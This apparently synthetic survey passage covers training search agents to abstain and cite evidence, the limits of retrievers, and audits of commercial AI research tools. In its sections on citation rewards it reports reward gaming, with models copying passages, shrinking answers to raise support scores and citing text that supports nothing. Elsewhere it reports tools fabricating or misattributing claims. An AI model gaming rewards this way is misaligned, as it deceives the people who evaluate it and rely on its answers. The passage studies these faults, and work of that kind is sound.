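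Liu and colleagues kept a reward of 0.5 for abstaining, but their method, BAPO, gives it only if no attempt in the group was right. Early in training, BAPO also withholds the reward unless abstentions fall below 5%, so that the model learns to search first. Later, it withholds the reward on questions where at least half the attempts gave different answers, which suggests that the model is still exploring. When a three-billion-parameter model was always rewarded for abstaining, it abstained on 53.1% of questions and had an accuracy of 30.6%. With BAPO, it abstained on 16.8% and its accuracy was 44.8%, close to the 45.1% from ordinary training.

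### How AWA-RL sets the payment

Zhang and colleagues instead vary the amount. Their method, AWA-RL (abstention-aware reinforcement learning), starts by having an ordinarily trained agent attempt the training questions. The share of attempts it gets right on a question is the estimate of *p*, with a minimum of 0.05. The base payment for abstaining on that question is

base payment = 1 − p^γ

where γ, the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1. A lower γ means a lower payment and more answering.

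| Estimated chance *p* | Payment at γ = 1 | Payment at γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

For a question with *p* = 0.3, answering earns 0.30 on average. Abstaining earns 0.70 at γ = 1, so the agent should abstain, but only 0.21 at γ = 0.2, so it should answer.

At γ = 0.2, the break-even *p* is about 0.25, so a fixed reward of 0.25 for abstaining would favour the same choice on every question if the agent's chances stayed at their estimates. But the chances change as the agent learns. If its chance on the example question rose from 0.3 to 0.6, the reward of 0.70 at γ = 1 would still favour abstaining, even though the agent could usually answer the question. The lower reward at γ = 0.2 leaves room for the agent to improve.

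The last step corrects the reward for abstaining when the agent abstains too often or too rarely across a batch. The expected abstention rate is 1 minus the batch average of p^γ. Suppose this is 25% and the agent abstains in 40% of attempts. That is a fifth of the way from 25% to 100%, so each reward moves a fifth of the way towards −1. The reward of 0.21 becomes about −0.03. If the agent abstains in only 10% of attempts, the rate is 60% of the way from 25% to 0, so the reward moves 60% of the way towards 1, to about 0.69. Zhang and colleagues smooth these corrections over successive batches so that random fluctuations affect the reward less.

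The correction heavily penalizes a collapse into constant abstention, but it means that abstaining, at −0.03, earns less than a fabricated answer. The expected rate also comes from the formula rather than from a count of the questions for which the searches found too little.

### What the payment achieved

All figures in the table are averages over HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. Precision is the percentage of answered questions that the agent got right, and the other figures are percentages of all questions.

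| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation, no payment | 55.2 | 43.6 | 1.2 | 55.9 |
| After imitation, fixed payment of 0.2 | 48.8 | 27.3 | 23.9 | 64.9 |
| After imitation, fixed payment of 0.4 | 46.9 | 19.3 | 33.8 | 70.8 |
| After imitation, AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9 | 27.9 | 19.2 | 66.2 |
| After imitation, AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8 | 15.9 | 38.3 | 73.8 |
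| From scratch, no payment | 49.3 | 49.0 | 1.7 | 50.0 |
| From scratch, AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 45.9 | 29.5 | 24.6 | 59.1 |

After imitation, AWA-RL at γ = 0.2 cut wrong answers by almost 16 points and correct answers by 2.3 points, so it avoided about seven wrong answers for each correct answer lost. A fixed reward of 0.2 avoided about two and a half for each correct answer lost. At stricter settings the advantage nearly disappears, since AWA-RL at γ = 1 lies close to the line between fixed rewards of 0.4 and 0.6. Zhang and colleagues didn't test fixed rewards between 0 and 0.2 on this model, and a small one might have done about as well as γ = 0.2. AWA-RL's clearest benefit is that it works from scratch, where every fixed reward they tried failed.

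The effect varied by benchmark. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the agent rewarded for abstaining did so on 34.1% of questions, and accuracy fell from 59.1% to 50.8%. On MuSiQue, the agent trained without that reward was wrong on 60% of questions, yet the rewarded agent abstained on only 13.7%, and accuracy barely changed. The rewarded agent abstained most on a benchmark where accuracy was already fairly high without the reward, perhaps because missing evidence is easier to notice there.

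Zhang and colleagues also tried to teach abstention through the training data, with poor results. They first added refusals to the examples that the model imitated. The model abstained on 11% to 13% of test questions, whether refusals made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the examples. Joren and colleagues' similar attempt with Mistral 7B did worse, as the model abstained less often than before.

They then mixed unanswerable questions into the reinforcement learning data. A model trained from scratch abstained on 6% of test questions when 10% of the training questions were unanswerable, and on 52% when 30% were. Its accuracy fell from 48.3% to 30.5% between those two settings. The model that had first learned by imitation abstained on less than 2% in every case, probably because it abstained too rarely during training for the reward to reinforce it.

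### Whether the agents recognise missing evidence

AWA-RL gives the same reward for abstaining on a given question whether the searches found everything or nothing. An agent could therefore learn that certain kinds of question are hard without learning to check what it has found. The reward still favours checking to some extent, because answering usually brings a higher reward than abstaining when the evidence is good.

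One of Zhang and colleagues' example runs shows the behaviour they want. The question was how many miles of highway there are in a city that the agent identified as Nanjing. The number was missing from the Wikipedia passage, which read "there are of highways". In its reasoning the agent considered 338 km, a total that the passage didn't give, but then answered that there was not enough information.

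An outside test was much less favourable. *EchoSpec* ran the released AWA-RL model on questions whose evidence had been deleted. In the set examined in detail, the model never explicitly abstained. In 59.6% of those runs it was still requesting another search when it reached the limit of four, and in 26.8% it guessed. Raising the limit to eight increased the abstention rate only to about 0.5%.

Zhang and colleagues had allowed 20 turns and shown the agent five passages per search instead of three, so the conditions differed. The model also almost never abstained on ordinary questions, which suggests that something else in the setup may not have suited it. *EchoSpec* presents a competing method as well. Still, abstention that disappears under a different search limit would be little use in a product.

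*EchoSpec* ties the reward more directly to the evidence. It trains the agent on altered copies of the corpus, including some with the key passage deleted. A correct answer earns 1 if the agent retrieved that passage and 0.25 if it didn't, and a wrong answer loses 0.1. Abstaining earns 1 if the passage was deleted and 0 if it wasn't. When the passage is in the corpus, the agent should therefore answer if its chance of being right is above 9% (0.1/1.1) when it has retrieved the passage, or above 29% (0.1/0.35) when it hasn't.

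Before this training, Qwen2.5 7B abstained on 49.2% of questions with deleted evidence. Training on exact match reduced this to 1.4%, while the new method reduced it only to 37.6%. But the agent trained with the new method also abstained on 27.8% of questions with intact evidence, only about 10 points less. Llama 3.1 8B learned to distinguish the two cases better, abstaining on 52.5% of questions with deleted evidence and 25.0% of those with intact evidence.

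The penalty for wrong answers affected abstention more than the requirement to retrieve evidence did. Removing the penalty reduced abstention to 20.6% on questions whose evidence had been deleted. Giving full reward for correct answers even when the agent hadn't retrieved the passage made no clear difference.

### Rewards for cited support

Rewarding abstention doesn't ensure that the remaining answers have support, and neither does rewarding correct answers. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) examined how often search agents attach citations to claims after the fact. On four datasets, Search-R1's rate differed from its base model's by between −1.2 and +4.3 points, and R-Search's by between −1.6 and +0.8. All of these differences could be due to chance.

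Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, a different group from the one behind AWA-RL, therefore added a reward for cited support. A language model first splits each training question into single facts about unnamed entities. For the Burma question these would be that king A reigned from 1171 to 1174, that B was A's father, and that B belonged to dynasty C. A judge model then checks whether the agent's final response names the entities and whether the cited pages support each fact. A fact counts only if a chain of supported facts connects it to the answer. The total reward for an attempt is

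reward = 0.7 × correct + 0.3 × correct × (share of facts supported ÷ highest share in the group)

Suppose an agent answers "Pagan" and cites pages for the reign and the dynasty but not for the father. Of the two supported facts, only the dynasty counts, because the reign is connected to the answer only through the father. If another attempt supported all three facts, this one gets 0.7 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.8.

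The researchers trained 4-billion- and 30-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 to search the web. To examine whether answers were supported separately from whether they were correct, they looked at BrowseComp questions that all the 30B agents had answered correctly. These questions contained 10.1 facts on average.

| 30B agent | Pages cited | Facts supported | Supported and connected |
|---|---|---|---|
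| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Rewarded for correct answers only | 3.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Also rewarded for cited support | 4.3 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

Training with an outcome reward, which scores only whether the answer is correct, lowered the share of facts behind correct answers that had cited support, from 61% to 52%. The new reward raised it to 65%. The agent trained with the new reward also answered more BrowseComp questions correctly, 24.8% compared with 18.9% for the outcome reward. The test of support uses the same criteria as the new reward, which favours this agent. Even so, a third of the facts behind its correct answers had no cited support.

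The design already blocks some ways of gaming the reward. Without the requirement that facts connect to the answer, agents learned to find entities that fitted isolated facts but were unrelated to the answer. The program also reads at most 20 cited pages, so an agent can't earn credit by citing everything. But the judge checks each fact against all the cited pages together, so a citation can still be attached to the wrong sentence. Agents also still have an incentive to guess, because a correct guess without any evidence earns 0.7 and abstaining earns nothing.

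AWA-RL also includes a citation reward, which gives more weight to citing passages for every needed step than to the answer itself. It subtracts points for irrelevant citations, again to discourage citing everything. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) bases 60% of its citation reward on content and 40% on structure, so well-formatted citations that support nothing could still earn part of it.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) report a severe case of such gaming in *Copying Is Not Grounding*. They gave models a fixed set of passages and rewarded them for the share of sentences in a long answer that a checker found supported. With Qwen3.5 9B, that share rose from 87.1% to 98.9%. But the share of words copied from the passages rose from 38.8% to 72.8%, the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14, and fewer answers contained the required facts. When they penalised copying, the model declined to answer 64.5%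 of questions.

The solution rewards only supported sentences that the model wrote itself and that add information beyond the question. Across four models and five datasets, the typical share of the models' own sentences that were unsupported fell by 38%. The models also declined to answer less often, even when the passages didn't contain the answer. Rewarding supported sentences can therefore make models less likely to decline, unless the training also rewards declining.

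Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, subtract a risk score from the reward. A small network computes the score from the answering model's internal activity rather than from the text. The share of answers with unsupported claims was 3 to 11 percentage points lower than with the best similar system, depending on the model. But the network was trained on pairs of true and false statements, not on answers and their evidence, so it could fail to flag a true claim that no document supports.

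### How these gains compare with those from better queries

The table compares Liu and colleagues' results on one model, Qwen2.5 7B, averaged over their four benchmarks. Wrong answers and abstentions are calculated from the published accuracy and precision.

| Agent | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, not told it may abstain | 41.2 | 58.8 | 0 |
| Untrained, told it may abstain | 39.1 | 42.3 | 18.6 |
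| Trained on correct answers | 51.7 | 48.3 | 0 |
| Trained with BAPO | 50.5 | 35.9 | 13.6 |

Ordinary search training turned about 10 points of wrong answers into correct ones. BAPO removed another 12 points of wrong answers, nearly all by replacing them with abstentions. Telling the untrained model that it could abstain removed more than 16 points, so a fair test of abstention training should include that instruction.

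Better queries account for at most part of the 10 points. Huang and colleagues' rewards for individual queries raised the share of questions with complete evidence by only 2 points, too small a gain to cut wrong answers by 16 points, as AWA-RL did. LeReT improved recall much more, but its experiment didn't count wrong answers separately from abstentions.

The two kinds of training also prevent some of the same fabrications. In the earlier invented example, better searching alone lowered the overall fabrication rate from 28% to 18%. Halving how often the agent fabricates when it lacks sufficient documents would instead lower the overall rate to about 17%, and doing both would lower it to 13%. Once an agent abstains more reliably, better queries prevent fewer fabrications, and more of their benefit comes from replacing abstentions with answers.

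## What better queries cannot fix: the retriever, the corpus and false sources

A query writer controls only the words of the query. If the retriever ranks the right passage too low to return it, however the query is worded, or if the corpus doesn't contain the passage, a better query writer can't help. Even a small share of such cases can spoil many answers that depend on a chain of searches.

### How failures compound over several hops

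Suppose a question needs four searches, each relies on the result of the last, and each succeeds 90% of the time. All four will succeed for 0.9⁴, or 66%, of such questions. If each search succeeds 70% of the time, all four will succeed for only 24%. To find all the evidence for 90% of these questions, a system would need each search to succeed more than 97% of the time.

This multiplication assumes that all questions are equally hard, but a question with an obscure first link may well have an obscure second one. If each search always succeeds for half the questions and succeeds 80% of the time for the other half, the average success rate is still 90%, but the system completes the chain for 70% of questions instead of 66%. The rates also have to come from runs in which the earlier searches worked. Otherwise, the second search's rate already includes the first search's failures, and multiplying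 the rates counts those failures twice.

An agent can do much better if it retries failed searches. If each search has a 70% chance of finding the passage it needs, one independent retry raises that to 91%, and raises the chance of completing four hops from 24% to 69%. But a retry helps only if the agent notices that the search failed and the query was the problem. If no query would find the passage for one hop in ten, the chance of completing all four hops can't exceed 66%, however many times the agent tries.

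### LeReT with a weaker retriever

Hsu and colleagues repeated LeReT with the default full-text search in Azure AI Search, Microsoft's commercial search service, instead of ColBERT. They collected new training queries with Azure so the model could adapt to it. The table shows Llama 3 8B's recall, in per cent, after the last hop.

| Query writer | HotpotQA, Azure | HotpotQA, ColBERT | HoVer, Azure | HoVer, ColBERT |
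|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 18.5 | 54.7 | 31.2 | 50.0 |
| Best shared prompt | 50.7 | 64.8 | 52.1 | 57.3 |
| LeReT | 60.0 | 77.1 | 62.6 | 76.9 |

Training doubled Azure's recall on HoVer and more than tripled it on HotpotQA. The trained model with Azure beat the untrained model with ColBERT but stayed 14 to 17 points behind the trained model with ColBERT, so better queries made up for only part of the difference between the retrievers.

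Most of that catching up came from the worked examples in the prompt. On HoVer, these examples cut the gap between the retrievers from 19 points to 5. LeReT training then widened the gap to 14 points, because it added almost twice as much with ColBERT as with keyword search. This may be because keyword search misses passages that use different words from the query, which leaves the model with fewer good queries to learn from.

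The untrained model's scores probably make keyword search look worse than it is. Its first HotpotQA query found 10.6% of the gold documents with Azure, while Qi and colleagues' tuned keyword search averaged 62.4% using the question itself as the query.

For long chains, a 14-point gap in recall can mean a larger gap in how often the searches find all the evidence. If the searches found each gold document independently, they would find all four for a claim that needs four 35% of the time at ColBERT's recall and 15% of the time at Azure's.

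### What a single vector can represent

Embedding retrievers have a different limit. If the embeddings have too few dimensions, no query can return certain combinations of documents. Suppose a retriever represents every query and document as a point on a circle, with four documents at north, east, south and west. A search returns the two documents nearest the query. Those two are always neighbours, so no query can return north and south together. With a third dimension, the documents can sit at the corners of a pyramid with four triangular faces, and a query can return any pair.

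Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a general version of this limit. Suppose that for every possible set of *k* documents out of *n*, some query scores all *k* above the rest by a gap of at least 2γ. Then the number of dimensions *d* must satisfy

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets. Each set needs its own query vector, these vectors must lie at least 2γ apart, and a space with few dimensions has room for only so many. For a million documents and a gap of 0.2, the minimum is 12 dimensions for pairs, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. Web-scale systems mostly use fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest embeddings in research have about 4,096.

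To test whether real models have trouble, Weller and colleagues built a benchmark called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short profiles of invented people, each listing just under 50 things the person likes, and 1,000 queries such as "Who likes quokkas?" Exactly two profiles answer each query. All the answers come from the same 46 profiles, and the queries cover nearly every possible pair of them.

The embedding models struggled to find even 20% of the right profiles in their top 100 results, although the task looks trivial. BM25 was almost perfect, and a ColBERT-style model scored between the two. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly when it could read the 46 profiles directly.

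### Whether dimension is to blame

Weller and colleagues attribute these failures to too few dimensions, but their formula makes that doubtful. It requires only 10 dimensions for pairs among 100,000 documents, and the models they tested have 1,024 to 4,096.

S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, use an older mathematical result to point out that five dimensions are enough for LIMIT. If the documents are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, document *j* can be represented by the five numbers 1, *j*, *j*², *j*³ and *j*⁴. For any two documents, there is a fourth-degree polynomial that is positive at their numbers and negative at all the others. The polynomial's five coefficients serve as the query vector, and each document's score is the polynomial's value at that document's number. Wang, Yin and colleagues, in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough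 for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, also conclude that the necessary dimension depends on *k*, the number of documents to retrieve, and not on the total number of documents.

Such vectors would be unusable in practice, because right and wrong documents would get almost identical scores. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) analyse this kind of construction in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*. For LIMIT's 50,000 documents, their guaranteed margin between these scores is below 10⁻²⁰, which ordinary rounding errors would wipe out. But they also prove that a margin close to the largest possible can be achieved with a number of dimensions proportional to *k* × log *n*. Going from a million documents to a billion raises that number by only half, which helps explain how embeddings with 768 dimensions can search 20 million passages.

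So the theorem is correct, but it doesn't explain the models' poor results on LIMIT. The models probably haven't learned to place these texts well. S and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen3 embedding model on similar data, and its recall in the top ten rose from about 1% to 40%. Weller and colleagues had reached only 2.8% with a different model and training set, so fine-tuning doesn't reliably fix the problem. It also lowered the Qwen3 model's recall in the top 100 on MS MARCO, a standard set of web search questions, from 63% to 38%. A ColBERT-style model reached 100% on LIMIT after the same kind of training and lost about one point on MS MARCO.

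Two later papers suggest that more training won't always be enough. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy* (2026) proves that for some tasks good vectors exist, but a broad class of learning algorithms can't find them efficiently. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) construct ranking tasks for which single vectors would have to be exponentially large, but a modest number of vectors per document is enough.

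The limit on sets of documents probably matters little for the questions in most search-agent benchmarks, because each search has to return only one or two particular passages and the agent can find the rest with other queries. In the circle example, one query can find north and another south. The limit matters more when a single query has to return a long list, such as every novel that meets an unusual combination of conditions.

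### Searching the text without an index

An agent can also do without the retriever. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a command line and the raw files of BrowseComp-Plus. The agents searched for exact words or patterns with standard tools such as grep, combined several conditions, and read the lines around each match. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 80.0% of the questions correctly this way, at a total cost of $1,016, compared with 69.0% at $1,440 with an embedding retriever.

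The command-line agent was right on 176 questions that the retriever agent got wrong, and the reverse happened on 76. The retriever agent had found no gold document for only 34 of those 176 questions. It had found some of them for 83 and all of them for 59, so the retriever's ranking was only part of the problem. In the benchmark's standard setup, a search shows just the beginning of each document, so much of the command-line agent's advantage may come from being able to look further into documents it has already found. Vuong and colleagues scored 94.9% on the same benchmark with GPT-5.4 and an ordinary index, which also suggests that indexes aren't the obstacle.

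A smaller test with GPT-5.4 nano on 100 of the questions is more surprising. All figures in the table are percentages.

| How the agent searched | Gold documents found | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 42.8 | 32 |
| Embedding retriever | 56.7 | 45 |
| Command line | 28.0 | 73 |

The command-line agent found half as many gold documents as the agent with the embedding retriever but answered far more questions correctly. Li and colleagues think it made better use of each document by searching inside it for names and dates to follow up. This helps accuracy, but it is less clear that it helps grounding. The agent found at least one gold document for 70 questions and answered 73 correctly, so it answered at least three correctly without finding any. Other documents may have supported those answers, but the test didn't measure this.

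### Larger corpora

Searching raw text takes more tool calls and becomes less accurate as the corpus grows. When Li and colleagues doubled the corpus from 100,000 to 200,000 documents, the Sonnet agent's accuracy on 100 questions fell by 13.6 points and its tool calls per question rose from 39 to 87. With 400,000 documents, its accuracy was 37.5%, and 20 runs hit the limit on tool calls. Vuong and colleagues describe two follow-up systems, DR-DCI and RISE, in which a retriever first selects a manageable set of documents and the agent then explores that set with command-line tools.

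An index handles growth better, but not perfectly. Suppose each irrelevant document has a 1 in 100,000 chance of outscoring the right one. About one will rank above it in a corpus of 100,000 documents, and about ten in a corpus of a million, which is enough to push it out of the top ten. When S and colleagues added a million unrelated web passages to SciFact, a collection of scientific abstracts, recall in the top ten fell by roughly 20% for single-vector embeddings.

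Better queries can offset some of this. In S and colleagues' tests, the scores of irrelevant documents roughly followed a bell curve, so the right document's rank in a corpus of a given size depends on how many standard deviations its score is above the mean of that curve. On a bell curve, about 1 in 100,000 irrelevant documents would score more than 4.3 standard deviations above the mean, and about 1 in a million would score more than 4.8. A query that raises the right document's score by half a standard deviation would therefore cancel out a tenfold increase in the size of the corpus.

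The number of documents is also a poor guide to difficulty. Vuong and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on 57 questions from BrowseComp-Plus with a corpus of 553 million web documents. It answered 68.4% correctly, compared with 51.3% on different questions with six million Wikipedia articles. Many of the web pages repeat the same facts, so each question has 117 relevant documents on average, and the agent needs to find only a few. Its recall was just 20.4%, but with so much repetition, recall doesn't indicate whether an agent had enough evidence.

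### Small changes of wording

Two people who ask the same question in different words may get different documents. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Hallucinations* by automatically rewording multiple-choice questions, using a BM25 search of Wikipedia and older language models, from GPT-J to Llama 3. Retrieval raised the number of questions that the models answered correctly under nearly every wording. But for many questions that the models had consistently got wrong without retrieval, the answers now changed with the wording. The retrieved documents also varied much more for these questions than for the others. Ganesh and colleagues didn't check that every paraphrase kept the original meaning, so some of the variation may be legitimate.

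How much wording matters depends on the retriever. Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the 46 LIMIT profiles with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", and left the queries unchanged. BM25's score fell by more than 89% and the Qwen3 embedding model's by 38.9%. A search agent can work around such a mismatch by trying another word, so training it to write better queries should help, provided it detects that the first search missed something.

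### False, outdated and conflicting documents

Better searching doesn't protect an agent from false documents. A page that wrongly puts Narathu in the Toungoo dynasty matches the query "Narathu dynasty" as well as a correct page does, so a search that ranks one highly will usually rank the other highly too. Recall doesn't measure this problem, because it counts only gold documents.

Models tend to follow retrieved text even when it is false. In Cheng and colleagues' test of whether a model uses its documents, altering the key fact in the retrieved text changed the model's correct answer about 94% of the time. The model probably couldn't have answered all of those questions from memory, so this figure isn't the rate at which documents override correct knowledge. It also comes from one small model, and stronger models may be misled less often.

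Following the documents is usually the right policy, which makes the problem hard to fix by training. Suppose the documents are right on 95% of questions, the model's memory is right on 70%, and their errors are independent. A model that always follows the documents is right 95% of the time. But on 3.5% of all questions (0.05 × 0.70), its memory holds the correct answer and it gives a false one because of the documents. Rewarding correct answers or supported ones would still favour following the documents.

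An agent that searches more is also more likely to read something false. If 2% of passages contain a relevant falsehood, an agent that reads nine passages has a 17% chance of reading at least one of them, and an agent that reads 30 has a 45% chance. The agent that reads more is also more likely to find a true passage that contradicts the false one, but this helps only if it compares the two.

When each search depends on the last, one false source can misdirect every search after it. If a page names the wrong man as Naratheinkha's father, the next search may return an accurate page about that man's dynasty. The answer is then wrong, even though every claim in it has a source and only one source is false. Checking the last page wouldn't reveal the error.

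Outdated documents cause the same problem, but it is harder to notice. An agent that searches the 2018 copy of Wikipedia for the British monarch will find Elizabeth II. If the reference answer is equally old, the benchmark scores the agent's answer as correct and the retrieval as complete, even though Charles III became king in 2022.

An agent that sides with the majority when documents disagree can be misled, because websites copy from one another. A third of the Yuanbao answers described earlier cited several addresses that led back to one origin. In a corpus where more than a hundred pages can repeat the same fact, that many can also repeat the same mistake, and an agent that searches more thoroughly will find more copies of it. To judge such a conflict, the agent needs information that a relevance score doesn't contain, such as who wrote each page, when, and where they got the claim.

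## Audits of search-backed products in use

Most of the experiments described so far scored short answers from research systems. Commercial products write paragraphs or whole reports with links, and auditors have checked some of these answers by comparing their claims with the linked pages. They found wrong or unsupported claims in a large share of answers, even where nearly every link led to a real and relevant page. The audits are less informative about searching, because only the audit of legal tools estimated how often a failed search contributed to an error.

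### Legal research tools in 2024

In late 2023 and early 2024, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two companies that dominate US legal research, began selling assistants that answer from the companies' databases. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested these claims with 202 questions. Some came from bar exams, some concerned law that courts disagree on or had recently changed, and 22 rested on a false premise. The researchers registered the questions publicly before running the tests, so they couldn't pick ones that the tools got wrong.

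The researchers scored every answer by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. Refusals counted as incomplete, and so did correct answers without citations. A fourth scorer, who hadn't seen the original scores, rescored 48 of the answers and agreed with the original scores on 85.4% of them.

This definition covers both fabrication and answers that accurately repeat an outdated source. In a trial run, Lexis+ AI gave an abortion standard that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022 and linked to a real case that described it, so by the definitions used earlier, the answer was wrong but supported.

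The table shows the results as percentages of all questions.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 62 | 17 |

Practical Law matched Lexis+ AI's overall hallucination rate only because it gave so few complete answers. Of the complete answers, 21% were hallucinated for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw and 46% for Practical Law. GPT-4 without search had a higher overall hallucination rate than all three, but when Westlaw and Practical Law answered, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

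Each tool listed the documents it had retrieved, so Magesh and colleagues could compare them with the answer and judge what had gone wrong. For each tool, the table shows the percentage of hallucinated answers that each cause contributed to. The columns add up to more than 100% because some answers had several causes.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
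| Poor retrieval | 47 | 20 | 34 |
| Source that doesn't apply (wrong court, wrong law or overruled) | 38 | 23 | 34 |
| Reasoning error | 28 | 61 | 49 |
| Agreeing with the user's mistake | 6 | 0 | 3 |

Better queries could have prevented some of these errors. One question was whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. Practical Law retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, but the underlying issue was negligence. A query writer that identified that issue first would probably have found more useful material.

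In other cases the model had the right text but misread it. One Westlaw answer said a court had recognised players' rights to the content they create in the game Second Life, but the cited passage described an announcement by the defendant, the company that runs the game.

If better searching had prevented every hallucination to which poor retrieval contributed, Lexis+ AI's rate would have fallen from 17% to about 9%, and Westlaw's from 33% to about 26%. Some of those answers had other faults and might still have been wrong. But naming the right jurisdiction in the query might have prevented some of the errors from inapplicable sources. Magesh and colleagues also couldn't see which passages the models had received, or tell whether the query or the retriever had caused a failed search.

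Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to Westlaw's assistant and granted it only after Magesh and colleagues had published their first results. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool after the test and said it promised "not perfection" but that all linked citations would be hallucination-free. That may be true in the narrow sense that the links lead to real cases. The rates are for the products as they were in spring 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest.

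### Medical references and news answers in 2025

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents SourceCheckup, a program that checks whether the cited sources support each statement in a medical answer. Doctors' assessments supported its results. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers were not fully supported, and the sources sometimes contradicted them. GPT-4o with web search did better than most, but about 30% of its statements lacked support, and nearly half its answers were not fully supported.

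These two figures suggest that the unsupported statements were concentrated in certain answers. If each statement independently had a 70% chance of support, only 17% of answers with five statements would be fully supported, but the real figure was more than half. Perhaps the search failed completely for some questions and the model answered anyway, but the published rates can't confirm this or show how many of the unsupported statements were false. A doctor might find many of them correct but be unable to verify them from the links.

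*When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026) adds that a source can support a health claim and still be inadequate, for example because it is out of date or covers a different group of patients.

In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published a much larger audit of news answers. According to the German broadcaster DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. In 31%, there were significant sourcing problems, including missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, and 20% had major accuracy problems.

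The overall sourcing figure is a poor guide to any one assistant, because Gemini accounts for much of it. In the full report by the EBU and BBC, 72% of Gemini's answers had sourcing problems, compared with under 25% for each of the other assistants. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 17%, and Gemini produced more than half of all the sourcing problems.

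The assistants had improved somewhat. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that 51% of answers had significant issues in a BBC study from February 2025, compared with 37% in the later EBU–BBC study. The 37% presumably covers only the BBC's share of the answers, since the later study's overall figure was 45%.

The audit's published categories describe what was wrong with an answer but not what caused the error. An outdated answer might come from a search that missed the latest article or from a model that didn't use it. The audit therefore can't show whether better queries would have helped.

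### Deep research agents in 2026

Deep research agents run dozens of searches and write a long report with citations. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write such reports, then checked each claim against each page it cited. For the 11 proprietary models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were about the right subject, but the share of claims that the pages supported ranged from 39% for GPT-5 mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

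The researchers describe a set of 130 questions, but every model's rate of producing a usable report is a multiple of one thirtieth. Each model therefore probably answered only 30 questions, so small differences between models are unreliable.

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that two of the models could make. The table shows the percentage of claims that the cited pages supported.

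| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

The average drop was 42 percentage points, while the links remained as valid and relevant as before. Onweller and colleagues conclude that too much information makes it harder for a model to state facts accurately. That is plausible, and it is a reason not to assume that more searching improves grounding. But better queries might find the evidence in fewer calls.

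The scoring method may also explain part of the drop. The program checks each cited page separately, so a sentence that correctly combines facts from two pages can fail twice. It also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. An agent that has read more pages probably writes more sentences of both kinds. A claim that fails the check may still have come from another page that the agent read but didn't cite.

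In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) could distinguish a missing citation from an invented claim because they had the full records of three open-source systems. In each system, several agents pass information along. Some search, others write notes on the results, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Hirsch and colleagues traced unsupported sentences in the reports back to an agent whose output didn't match its input. They call the error a hallucination if the agent's input didn't fully support the sentence, and otherwise a citation error, such as a dropped or incomplete citation.

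All figures in the table are percentages.

| System | Sentences with adequate citations | Errors that were hallucinations | Errors that began with the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia AI-Q | 58.7 | 31 | 84.7 |
| MS-Agent | 28.5 | 11 | 52.6 |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1 | 95 | 100 |

Multiplying the error rate by the share of errors that were hallucinations gives a rough estimate of the share of sentences that were at least partly invented: 13% for AI-Q, 8% for MS-Agent and 88% for TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small model throughout. MS-Agent may therefore have invented less than AI-Q, even though its citations make it look far worse. Some of those citations pointed to an agent's internal notes instead of a web page.

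These estimates could be too low because the trace stops at the first error. If the orchestrator drops a citation from a claim that an earlier agent had made up, the method records only the dropped citation. In AI-Q, the agents that write research notes made mistakes, mostly hallucinations, in 71% of their sampled sentences.

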